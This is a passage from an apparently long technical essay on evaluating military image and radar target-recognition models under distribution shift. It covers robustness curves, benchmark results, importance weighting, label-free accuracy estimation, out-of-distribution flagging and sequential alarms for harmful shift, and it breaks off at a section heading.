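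Testers need to measure a model at enough levels of shift to find a sudden jump in its error rate. Suppose a detector misses 3% of vehicles when nets cover less than 40% of their surface, and 50% when nets cover more. Testing only with no nets and with full nets would give miss rates of 3% and 50%, and a line drawn between those two points would wrongly suggest that performance declines gradually.

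Finally, the evaluator decides how much error to allow at each distance. Brown and colleagues think the requirement may be more lenient when the sensors or threats differ greatly from those the designers assumed. For example, an evaluator might allow 5% error on familiar images, 10% with a new camera and 15% with a new camera in snow. This is a fair way to judge a developer, who can't prepare equally well for everything. It is less suitable for judging whether the model is good enough for a mission, because a missed launcher does the same harm whether or not the image was unfamiliar. The acceptable error for the mission therefore has to be decided separately, even if a contractor's model passes at 15%.

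The procedure can require a lot of resources, and its authors do not think every application needs it. They recommend it where the true distribution is uncertain or likely to change, which is true of most of the military uses described so far.

### Ways of producing the change

Testers can perturb inputs at random or search for the most damaging perturbation. Random changes, such as added sensor noise, show how the model copes on average with common faults. In a worst-case test, an optimisation procedure looks for the change of a given size that is most likely to make the model err on each image. The two results can differ greatly for changes of the same size, because most random noise hardly affects the model's output. Brown and colleagues advise evaluators to report both, even where no enemy is likely to tamper with the inputs, since the search may reveal weaknesses that nobody suspected.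 They describe the worst-case curve as a lower bound on robustness. That is true only if the search finds the most damaging change, so the report to the operators should state how thorough the search was.

Testers can also choose between changing the measurement and changing the real scene. In an audio system, they can add noise to a recording or have a speaker repeat the phrase in a noisy room. Changing the recording is usually easier and cheaper, but it may be hard to tell which real conditions the change corresponds to. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both approaches with drone video. Its example of detecting people used footage blurred with standard software, while its vehicle example used two real drones, one with a poorer camera. The drones also differed in viewing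 angle, which a software blur would not reproduce.

Researchers commonly simulate occlusion of vehicles in radar images by setting part of the image to zero. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a large set of radar images of vehicles, real occlusion looks different. Trees and buildings block some of the echo from the vehicle but also add echoes of their own, so a model that can recognise vehicles in images with blank patches may still fail when the vehicles are under trees.

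Real scenes take far more work. In one project, eight people spent six months collecting images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors then worked for about four months. The whole project took nearly two years and covered 40 types of vehicle.

Holding out whole categories of existing data avoids the expense of collecting new data. Brown and colleagues mention a variant of cross-validation in which developers set aside entire categories, such as every image from one region, instead of random examples. If a programme has images from five regions, holding out each in turn produces five scores. These give a rough idea of how the model might perform in a sixth region, and a wide spread between them is itself a warning.

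The result of a shifted test also depends on what remains in the training data. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on radar images of the 40 vehicle types taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees (the angle at which the radar looks down) and tested them at 60 degrees. Accuracy was 22.4%. When he added 60-degree images of 30 of the types to the training data, accuracy on the other ten types at 60 degrees fell to 9.0%, and the networks assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten to one of the 30 types. The networks had probably learned to associate the look of the steeper angle with the types they had seen there.

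This resembles a real reference library, which covers most vehicles at most angles but has a few gaps. Accuracy on the 30 well-covered types was 68.6%, so a user would have little reason to suspect a problem at that angle. Removing the angle for every vehicle would have given an accuracy of 22.4% and missed the more dangerous case, in which only some vehicles lack it.

### Choosing between two models

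Suppose a force has to choose between two vehicle detectors. Model A's error rate is (2 + 6d)% and model B's is (5 + 2d)%, where d is the distance from the training data. On an ordinary test, where d = 0, A looks better, at 2% against 5%. The two models have the same error rate, 6.5%, at d = 0.75, and B has the lower error beyond that. If the limit is 15%, A passes up to d = 13/6, or about 2.2, and B up to d = 5.

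Brown and colleagues would favour B, because they advise the department to prefer models that tolerate larger changes before falling below the required performance, even if those models do slightly worse on the original test set. But if the detector watches one road from a fixed mast and d never exceeds 0.5, A is the better choice because the force never needs B's extra tolerance.

So we cannot settle the question from the curves without some knowledge of how often each value of d will occur. Suppose 90% of vehicles appear at d = 0.2 and 10% at d = 4, perhaps because one patrol in ten goes into snow.

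| | Error at d = 0.2 | Error at d = 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.2% | 26% | 5.5% |
| Model B | 5.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| A below d = 0.75, B above | 3.2% | 13% | 4.2% |

Model A has the lower average error but exceeds the 15% limit on every patrol in snow, while Model B never exceeds it. Each model's error is a linear function of d, so its average error depends only on the average of d. That average is 0.58 here, and Model A has the lower average error whenever it is below 0.75. Whether a model stays within the limit on every patrol depends on the largest values of d, and the average gives little information about those. The force therefore has to decide whether a low average error matters more than keeping the worst patrols within the limit.

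Using both models gives the best result in the table, but only if operators can tell what d is at the time. They can if d depends on something they know, such as the radar's angle or the presence of snow, but probably not if it depends on camouflage they have never seen.

The enemy may also influence d. A change that is easy for the enemy to make and puts its vehicles at d = 3 would raise A's error to 20% and B's to 11%. If the enemy adapts, the past frequency of each value of d is a poor guide to its future frequency, and the case for B becomes much stronger.

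The curves are estimates. At d = 0.5 the true errors are 5% and 6%. If the testers use 400 separate images for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so they could easily rank the models the wrong way round. If nobody tested beyond d = 2, the claim that B passes up to d = 5 is even less certain, because it assumes that B's error follows the same straight line where there are no data.

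### What controlled tests have found

The best-known collection of such tests is *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten data sets from fields including medicine, wildlife cameras and satellite imagery. Models performed worse on the shifted data in all ten. In the satellite task, where models classify buildings and land use, accuracy in the worst region was 32.3% on images from a period missing from the training data, compared with 48.6% when the training data included some images from that period.

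Both figures come from the same test images, which makes the comparison fairer than the usual one between a score on familiar data and a score on new data. The new data may simply be harder, yet many evaluators attribute the whole difference to shift. *WILDS* gives the example of counting heads of wheat, which is harder where the wheat grows densely, whatever the model trained on. It also reports that models using police records of street searches did much worse for some groups and locations. Training models specifically on those groups did not help, so shift was not the cause. An evaluator who mistook such a difference for shift would collect data that could not fix it.

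The benchmark includes data sets with large drops in performance and leaves out others where performance hardly changed, so it does not show how large a typical loss is. In its satellite task, three training methods designed to make models more robust all did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 30.0 to 31.7%. A developer's statement that it used robust training therefore cannot replace a test.

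Radar studies provide more recent figures that are closer to military use. For *ATRNet-STAR*, a drone collected radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two radar bands. Researchers trained ten networks and tested them with one condition changed at a time. The table gives the accuracy of three of these networks. ConvNeXt and ViT come from general image recognition, while HDANet was built for radar and also learns to separate the vehicle from its background. Random guessing would score 2.5%.

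| Test data | ConvNeXt | HDANet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of conditions as in training | 96.0% | 89.1% | 76.4% |
| The other radar band | 88.4% | 79.5% | 65.7% |
| Other polarisations (orientations of the radar wave) | 83.1% | 63.1% | 53.6% |
| Depression angle of 30°, after training at 15° | 63.2% | 54.0% | 43.7% |
| Depression angle of 45° | 45.1% | 32.7% | 31.0% |
| Depression angle of 60° | 21.3% | 12.3% | 16.7% |
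| Vehicles seen from other sides | 21.1% | 16.4% | 29.0% |
| Cluttered scenes, after training on open ground | 16.5% | 33.6% | 12.9% |

The losses range from mild to almost total. ConvNeXt lost about eight points when the radar band changed, and nearly 80 when the setting changed from open ground to towns, factories and woodland. Because the loss depends so heavily on the kind of shift, a contractor who reports "performance under shift" should have to name the change.

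ConvNeXt and HDANet also behave like models A and B. ConvNeXt leads by seven points on familiar data and trails by 17 in new scenes. If the depression angle changes instead, ConvNeXt stays ahead throughout. ViT had the lowest accuracy of all ten networks on familiar data and in new scenes, but the highest on vehicles seen from other sides. The choice between models depends on which change the force expects, and a single curve that put all these changes on one axis would conceal that. (At 33.6%, of course, no force would want to field the winner either.)

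Some of these losses have causes other than the shift. The networks in the shifted tests trained on roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images instead of 68,000. In a separate test without any deliberate shift, ConvNeXt still reached 81.6% with 18,000 training images and 50 vehicle types, so a smaller training set might explain a drop of about 14 points, but not one of 80. The cluttered scenes are also not too difficult in themselves. They supply about 80% of all the images, so even if all of ConvNeXt's errors on familiar data had been in these scenes, its accuracy there would have been about 95%.

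That baseline probably overstates performance. Its creators split the images at random, and Shaya points out that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, which a random split can put in both the training and test sets.

Shaya also investigated why the scene matters so much. On MSTAR, an older public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, a network scored 73.3% after he blanked out the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of background. Guessing would have scored 10%. On the newer data set, a network scored 63.3% without the vehicle. The networks had learned which backgrounds tended to go with which vehicles, an accident of how people collected the images.

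A network trained on open ground scored 96.8% on other images of open ground but 22.8% on cluttered scenes. When Shaya showed it only the vehicle, in both training and testing, it scored 30.8% on the cluttered scenes. Removing the background raised the score by eight percentage points, which is strong evidence that the background was misleading the network, although most of the loss remained.

Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched ConvNeXt on complete images but scored four to six points higher with the vehicle removed, so it relied more on the background. In new scenes it scored 16.8%. These results come from a single author who used one training recipe for each network, and the official results rank the two networks in the opposite order in new scenes. But neither set of results suggests that broader pre-training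 has solved the problem.

Vehicle detectors trained on aerial images of one region also do not transfer well to others, according to *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory. Adapting the detectors with inexpensive, less detailed labels from the new region raised a standard detection score by 4 to 23% over training on the original region alone. A poor result on a shifted test set is therefore sometimes a reason to collect a modest amount of local data rather than abandon the model.

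A change of sensor does not always harm performance. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), researchers moved a model to a satellite whose sensor differed from those that took its training images. Its cloud detection became substantially worse, but its flood mapping improved modestly. They tested the model on different images before and after the move, so the flood images from the new satellite may just have been easier.

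### Whether distance predicts error

A robustness curve helps with a fielding decision only if distance has some regular relation to error. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a natural candidate. If P(x) is the probability of input x in the field and Q(x) its probability in the training data, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all inputs. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the field data concentrate on inputs that were rare in training. Take the earlier detector, with 5% snow in its training data and 80% in the field. Treating "snow" and "bare ground" as the only two inputs, and using natural logarithms, the divergence is

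0.8 · log(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.95) ≈ 1.9

If the training data had no snow at all, Q would be zero for snow and the divergence infinite.

This calculation was easy because there were only two categories. A real image has thousands of pixels, and almost every image is unique, so testers can't count how often each one occurs. They have to reduce images to a few features or fit a statistical model to them, and the result depends on which features or model they choose.

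The divergence also doesn't account for how the model's error rate varies between kinds of image. If dry grass replaced the snow in the same proportions, the divergence would still be 1.9. But if the detector errs on 20% of images with snow and only 3% of those with dry grass, its overall error is 16.4% in the snowy theatre and 2.8% in the grassy one.

In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lose more accuracy when the distance between data sets is larger. They used a different measure of distance, optimal transport, which calculates the least effort needed to turn one data set into the other, where moving between similar images takes little effort. Using satellite images from 25 countries, they trained a model on images from one country, tested it on images from another, and measured how much less accurate it was than a model trained on images from the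 second country.

The rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.65, depending on the measure of similarity. Plain geographical distance did worst, explaining 9% of the variation in the losses, and the best measure explained 41%. The best measure needed only the images' coordinates, which it fed to a network that had learned from photographs what different places tend to look like, so an evaluator could calculate it before having any images from the theatre. The researchers consider their distances effective predictors, and they probably are for deciding which countries to test first. But a measure that leaves 59% of the variation unexplained is too weak to support a promise about the error rate in a particular country.

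A physical quantity such as an angle is a better guide to accuracy on average. In Shaya's experiments, which used the same number of training images in every case, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Individual cases varied widely around those means. Networks trained at 45 degrees scored 71.9% when tested at 30 degrees but only 41.6% at 60, although both gaps were 15 degrees. They scored 47.4% at 15 degrees, so they did better across that 30-degree gap than across the 15-degree gap to 60, the opposite of what an evaluator would expect from the averages alone.

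These results cast more doubt on the distance axis than on the tests. If model B makes fewer errors than model A on images from a new camera, that remains true whatever distance the evaluator assigns to the camera. Distance matters for estimating performance between or beyond the tested conditions, or for placing a new theatre on the curve. It seems safer to draw a separate curve for each kind of change, to use a quantity that operators can observe, and to check on held-out data that error rises with it. Shaya proposes a rule that needs nothing beyond this. Because the radar's angle is always known, software can calculate the gap in angle to the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

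### Simulated data and their own shift

Testers often simulate conditions they cannot photograph. But simulated images differ from real ones, so a test on simulated snow measures the combined effect of the snow and the simulation. If a detector's error rises from 2% to 12%, the evaluator can't tell how much of the increase would occur in real snow. The test could also underestimate the real error, because simulated scenes tend to be tidier. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses MSTAR images and careful simulations of the same vehicles, and notes that the simulated backgrounds are more benign than the measured ones.

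With such pairs of real and simulated images of the same conditions, a tester can separate the two effects. The tester first measures how much the simulation alone changes the error, then compares simulated snow with simulated bare ground instead of with photographs. This assumes that the simulator's faults are about equally harmful in both, which the tester can check only with at least a few real images of snow.

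*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes another check, in which researchers train a recogniser on simulated images, test it on MSTAR, and treat the score as a measure of how well the simulator represents reality. Shaya's results complicate this because part of any high score on MSTAR comes from the accidental link between vehicles and backgrounds, which simulated images need not contain. A recogniser trained on simulated images may therefore score lower even if the simulator draws the vehicles perfectly.

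Better simulators do not necessarily remove the difficulty. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) explains that slow, realistic simulators fail to cover the full range of real measurements, while fast, simplified ones produce images that do not overlap with those measurements. The paper presents its simulator, Salsa, as the solution and reports that it can make 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card. This speed lets testers cover many more combinations of vehicle, angle and ground, but they still need real measurements to determine whether the images resemble real ones.

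Machine-learning image generators have made it possible to test the effect of one change at a time. When a detector fails in a new region, the terrain, season and camera have usually all changed at once, and *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks because they cannot show which change was responsible. It generates images in which these factors vary separately. Separate tests help find a fault, but they can underestimate the error in the field. In the satellite task of *WILDS*, the difference in performance between regions appeared only when the images also came from a later period. A programme that tests snow and a new camera separately should therefore also test them together if its crews will encounter them together.

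### Changes that nobody thought of

Testers can include in these data sets only the changes that someone has thought of. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes assessing a model on novel inputs as challenging because it is difficult to predict how an environment may change. An opponent will try to make those changes harder to predict. A detector could degrade gracefully under snow, blur, a new camera and a new region, and still fail against a decoy design that no intelligence report had mentioned.

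Passing several tests on shifted data gives only limited grounds for confidence that a model will cope with another change. In the table above, ViT came first of ten networks under one change and last under another. The tests may still be useful even if they don't predict the exact change, because a model that copes with many different changes may have learned what a vehicle looks like instead of some accident of the training data. It would then be more likely to cope with a change that nobody tested. Shaya's experiments with the background give this some support, since they identify one such accident and show how it leads to failure elsewhere.

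Testers can at least rely less on their own imagination. Worst-case searches find weaknesses that no one proposed. Blanking out the vehicle takes one extra training run and can reveal that the model relies on the background, even before anyone knows where the force will go. Holding out categories provides unexpected test cases from existing data, especially if the evaluator chooses the categories without telling the developer. Evaluators should also revise the list of changes when intelligence improves, as Brown and colleagues advise for test sets in general.

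Some tasks have lacked even the obvious tests. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) introduces a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images across different cities. It reports that the largest earlier data set with labels checked by people had 514 images and did not assign separate cities to training and testing. Users of that data set therefore could not measure what happens when a model moves from one city to another.

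Smith and colleagues recommend comparing the training and test data with samples from the place where the system will operate, and using independent data from that place if any exist. Even a small sample may contain a change missing from the evaluator's list. Early in a deployment, these samples are usually unlabelled, so testers can see that the images look different but can't directly count the model's errors on them.

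## Judging performance from field data that have no labels

When a force reaches a new theatre, its aircraft may collect thousands of images within days, long before anyone has established which vehicles in them are military. Evaluators can estimate the model's error in the theatre by combining these unlabelled images with the labelled images on which they tested it earlier, but every method of doing so relies on an assumption about the new data that they cannot confirm from the unlabelled images.

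### Reweighting the old test results

Importance weighting corrects a test score for a different mix of inputs. Each test example counts for more if inputs like it are commoner in operation than in the test, and for less if they are rarer. If p_test(x) and p_operational(x) are the probabilities of input x in the two settings, then

w(x) = p_operational(x) / p_test(x)

operational error = average over the test examples of w(x) · error(x)

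where error(x) is 1 if the model got the example wrong and 0 if it got it right.

Suppose a detector has an error rate of 2% on the 900 daytime images in its test set and 20% on the 100 night-time images. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. The camera's timestamps then show that 60% of the operational images were taken at night.

| | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
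| Errors | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Share of test images | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of operational images | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.44 | 6 | |
| Weighted errors | 8 | 120 | 128 |

The weighted errors total 128 per 1,000 images, so the expected operational error is 12.8%. Calculating this figure requires no labelled operational images because the weights depend only on the time of day.

The new estimate is less precise than the original score. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

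(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / 3,778 ≈ 265

The 1,000 test images are now equivalent to about 265 equally weighted ones, because 60% of the weight rests on 100 night images. The standard error rises from 0.6 to about 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than expected from 265 images, because the results at night also vary more. An evaluator could get the same precision by labelling about 190 randomly chosen operational images, without assuming anything about how the theatre differs from the test. A force that can label a couple of hundred images correctly should therefore do so, even if it also uses weighting.

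Time of day is an easy case because it has two values and a clock records it. For differences that are harder to count, evaluators can train a second model to distinguish operational images from test images, using equal numbers of both. If this model gives a test image a probability c of being operational, the image's weight is c/(1 − c). When the operational images come from a new camera, the second model may separate the two sets almost perfectly, which gives a few test images very large weights, and the effective sample size becomes very small. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions reducing this problem by estimating weights only for slices of the data that affect the evaluated model's errors. For a vehicle detector, the slices might be defined by darkness, snow and viewing angle.

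Weighting fails if the test data contain no inputs of the relevant kind. If the test set had contained only daytime images, p_test would be zero for night, and there would be no night image to weight. Software that rescales the remaining weights to average 1 would report an error of 2%, the daytime figure. The data support only a range, from 0.4 × 2% = 0.8% if the detector makes no errors at night to 60.8% if it is always wrong. Evaluators can detect this problem by checking, before rescaling, whether the weights average about 1 over the test set. Here they would average 0.4, because 60% of the operational images have no counterpart in the test set. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, similarly note that the statistical guarantees for training a model with importance weights typically become vacuous when the original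 data do not cover the new inputs.

Weighting also assumes that P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, has stayed the same. Suppose the pickup trucks that only farmers used to drive make up 10% of the operational images, and half of them now carry troops. The detector labels them all civilian, which matches the old test labels, so the weighted estimate includes no errors on these trucks. The detector is actually wrong on half of them, which adds five percentage points to the overall error rate. Evaluators can't detect this from the unlabelled images because the trucks look the same as before.

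Podkopaev and Ramdas call assumptions of this kind unverifiable and often unrealistic. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, methods for estimating performance without labels commonly make such assumptions, and researchers have studied these methods mainly under strong assumptions about the source of the change. The paper deals with cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty, as when snow arrives in the same week that a camera mounting works loose.

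### Estimates from the model's confidence

Evaluators can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence scores. If these are calibrated on the operational data, their average equals the accuracy. A variant uses the share of images that score above a threshold. If a detector is right on 95% of the test images, evaluators choose a threshold that 95% of those images score above, such as 0.7. If 88% of the operational images score above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

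Both calculations depend on confidence falling in step with accuracy when conditions change. Li, Kamnitsas and Mobarak I. (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, report that deep networks produce overconfident probabilities, often more so when some classes are much rarer than others. Military detectors face this imbalance when, for example, they must find a few launchers among many trucks. The paper introduces MOVAL, a tool that adjusts confidence separately for each class and then estimates accuracy and other measures, and reports state-of-the-art results. But an adjustment fitted to older labelled data cannot remove overconfidence that appears only in the new theatre.

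*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that existing methods take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, and that this evidence becomes less reliable under distribution shift because the model's predictions are biased. If a detector classifies vehicles under nets as bushes with 99% confidence, its average confidence will stay high however many vehicles it misses. The paper adds a foundation model as a second source of evidence, which helps if the two models make different mistakes. In Shaya's radar experiments, a foundation model relied on the background even more than an ordinary network did, so the two could easily have been wrong about the same images.

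*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracked one language model's accuracy and perplexity during training. Perplexity is a score calculated from the probabilities the model assigns, and lower is better. On familiar data, accuracy and perplexity improved together, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and a standard measure of performance. On shifted data, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, which the paper attributes to rising confidence. A team that used perplexity to choose a version for a new theatre could therefore reject the most accurate one. The result comes from one experiment and doesn't establish how often this happens.

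### Accuracy on the line

Evaluators who have tested many models in both familiar and new conditions can look for a pattern across them. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models' accuracy on shifted data tended to rise nearly linearly with their accuracy on familiar data. This relation held across different model designs, training times and amounts of training data, for tasks that included classifying satellite images and identifying wildlife. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

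The line appears after a probit transformation, which applies the inverse of the normal distribution function and stretches differences near 0 and 100%. In an example with invented figures, evaluators have labelled results from a new theatre for models 1 and 2 but not for model 3.

| | Familiar data | Probit | New theatre | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 93.3% | 1.5 | 69.1% | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 97.7% | 2.0 | 84.1% | 1.0 |
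| Model 3 | 99.4% | 2.5 | 93.3% (predicted) | 1.5 |

Each probit is one unit lower in the new theatre, so the line predicts 93.3% for model 3. Any two models lie on a line, so a real evaluation would need many more. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that analysts usually judge whether the line holds by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

Fitting the line requires labels from the new theatre, though only for the models already tested there. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a version by Baek and colleagues that needs none. They found that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree does too, and evaluators can measure agreement without knowing the right answers. But agreement no longer tracks accuracy if the networks have learned a spurious correlation, such as an accidental link between a vehicle and its background, because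 networks that have learned the same link can agree on the same wrong answer. In those experiments the agreement results lay above the accuracy results, so an estimate based on agreement would have been too high.

More recent studies cast doubt on the linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched the shifted data for groups of images on which the relation reverses. In one task, 1,800 models classified chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system by whether they showed any abnormality. Over all 71,433 shifted images, accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on shifted ones had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so models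 that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on that subset. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images (16%).

The search looked for negative correlations, so it was likely to find some. To guard against this, the researchers chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with others. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The extent of the reversal varied a lot, and in a data set of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear reversal held only 6% of the images.

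These subsets can be hard to describe. In the X-ray subset, one category of chest condition was somewhat more common than in the full set (68% against 61%), and a few patient characteristics also differed, but no simple rule identifies the affected images. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried selecting the images farthest from the familiar data, but this did not find the reversals. The search for these subsets uses labels, so an evaluator with unlabelled images has no obvious way to find the group on which the favoured model does worst.

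An earlier paper by Salaudeen and others, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that the line is common in published benchmarks because they leave out harmful changes in spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows how the correlation can turn negative when training labels contain errors and the images contain misleading features. In its experiment with coloured digits, the colour usually matched the digit in training but less often in the test. When some training labels were wrong, models that fitted the training data completely showed a negative correlation. The correlation stayed positive when the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training early. They also found a negative correlation in satellite images, using the same dataset as one of Miller and colleagues' positive examples.

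Military data often have wrong labels and misleading backgrounds, so a force has particular reason to check that the line holds before relying on it. In the *ATRNet-STAR* radar results, for example, ConvNeXt beat HDANet on familiar data but lost to it in cluttered scenes. Two networks are too few to measure a correlation, but an evaluator who used the line to choose between them would have picked the worse one for cluttered scenes.

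### A bound with a term that needs labels

Domain adaptation is the study of how a model trained in one setting can work in another. Its best-known theoretical result, due to Ben-David and colleagues, puts an upper limit on a model's error in the new setting. For a model h from a set of possible models H,

operational error of h ≤ familiar error of h + ½d + λ

The quantity ½d measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Two models in H may disagree more often on operational inputs than on familiar ones, or less often, and ½d is the largest difference between these two disagreement rates over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of familiar error and operational error that any single model in H achieves.

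The proof is short when there are two classes, such as military and civilian. Let h* be the model that achieves λ. If h is wrong about an operational input, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The operational error of h is therefore at most that of h* plus the rate at which they disagree in operation. That rate is at most ½d higher than on familiar data. On familiar data, the models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since λ is the sum of h*'s errors on familiar and operational data.

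Evaluators can measure the familiar error with their old labels. They can also estimate d, within a margin of error, without new labels, because they can see whether two models disagree without knowing which is right. But they cannot measure λ without operational labels, because it includes an error rate on operational data. Suppose the operational images look exactly like the test images, but 30% of them now need the opposite label. Then d is zero while λ is at least 30%, because any model that is right about one of those images under the old labels is wrong under the new ones. An evaluator who assumed that λ was negligible would report a bound equal to the familiar error.

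*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) sets out a related bound with separate terms for changed labels and changed inputs. The term for changed labels is twice the average difference between the old and new labelling rules, and measuring it again requires operational labels. The term for changed inputs is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any group of inputs. In the day-night example this distance is at least 50%, because night images make up 10% of the test data and 60% of the operational data. Doubling it gives at least 100%, so the bound allows any error rate, whereas importance weighting gave 12.8%. These bounds show which assumptions an estimate needs, but they are often too loose to provide the estimate.

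### Flagging unfamiliar inputs, and abstaining

Once a model is in use, operators need warnings about individual images as well as an average error rate. Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Just before a network assigns a label, it converts the image into a list of numbers. A common method flags the image as unfamiliar if this list is far from those of all the training images.

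In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories tested whether such flags indicate accuracy. They trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with heavy noise added so that the networks would also work on real images. They set the threshold so that about 1% of familiar images would exceed it, then examined four of the networks in detail. The table gives the range across those four.

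| Images | Share flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at a similar radar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, at a radar angle of about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The software flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones at the same angle, yet all four networks classified the simulated ones more accurately. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images also had the highest accuracy, though that set had only 114 images of two vehicle types. The researchers conclude that out-of-distribution detection cannot replace measuring performance. They report similar results, not yet published at the time, with another method that also uses the network's internal numbers.

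Their figures show that the flags still have some use. On the real images at the familiar angle, all four networks were less accurate on flagged images than on the rest. The best network was right on 91.7% of the 913 unflagged images and 77.8% of the 432 flagged ones. An operator could use the flags for abstention, in which the software withholds an answer on doubtful inputs and passes them to a person. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version, in which a classifier gives a warning instead of a label if its confidence falls below a threshold.

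Abstaining on flagged images would raise the accuracy of this network's answers from 87.2% to 91.7%. Analysts would have to examine 432 images (32% of the total), about 336 of which the network had classified correctly. About 76 of the network's 172 wrong answers would still go unflagged. At 30 degrees, where conditions had changed most, the network would abstain on 109 of 114 images, leaving analysts with almost all the work.

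Before relying on such a tool, a buyer should ask what kinds of unfamiliar input its makers tested it on. The laboratories' paper notes that most algorithms and benchmarks in this field deal only with objects from new classes. In the paper's own tests, the software flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. A vendor could therefore report excellent detection on inputs that no radar operator would meet. The software will also not flag the pickup trucks carrying troops, however well it recognises unfamiliar images, because the images of the trucks are familiar and only the correct label has changed.

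### A test for harmful shift

Many shifts do no harm, so a system that raises an alarm at every change will waste operators' time, and they may learn to ignore it. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that raises an alarm only when a model's error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

The evaluator first calculates an upper confidence bound on the error in the original conditions, using labelled test data. As labels arrive from the field, the software calculates a lower confidence bound on the error there and updates it each time. It raises an alarm when

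lower bound on field error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

Suppose a detector has a measured error of 3% on 1,000 test images, with an upper bound of 5.5%. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the field error exceeds 10.5%.

The lower bound must stay valid however often someone checks it. An ordinary confidence bound is designed for one check at a sample size fixed in advance, and each further check adds another chance of a false alarm. In the researchers' simulation, an ordinary bound with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% quickly exceeded that rate when checked continuously. Their method uses wider bounds that hold simultaneously at all times, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level.

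They tested it on handwritten digits that were blurred, moved within the frame or overlaid with a zigzag. A network trained on clean digits consistently performed poorly only on the moved digits, arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In another experiment, on photographs of objects, only the densest of three levels of fog consistently harmed performance. A person looking at the unlabelled images could easily have flagged the wrong changes as harmful.

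Smaller increases in error take more labels to detect. In the example above, if the field error is really 20%, a one-off test needs roughly 70 labels before the lower bound is likely to pass 10.5%. If the field error is 12%, it needs about 1,800. Bounds that permit continuous checking need more. A force that obtains five labels a day would therefore take at least two weeks to detect the larger increase and about a year to detect the smaller one.

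The method allows for conditions that keep changing, but it then tracks the average error since monitoring began, which moves slowly after a long quiet period. Suppose the detector has an error of 3% on its first 10,000 labelled images, and then the enemy changes its camouflage and the error jumps to 20%. The average passes 10.5% only after about 7,900 more labelled images. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the software starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of these tests does. This responds faster to a sudden change, but it guarantees only a minimum average time before a false alarm, rather than a high probability that one never happens.

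### Why labels come late or never in combat

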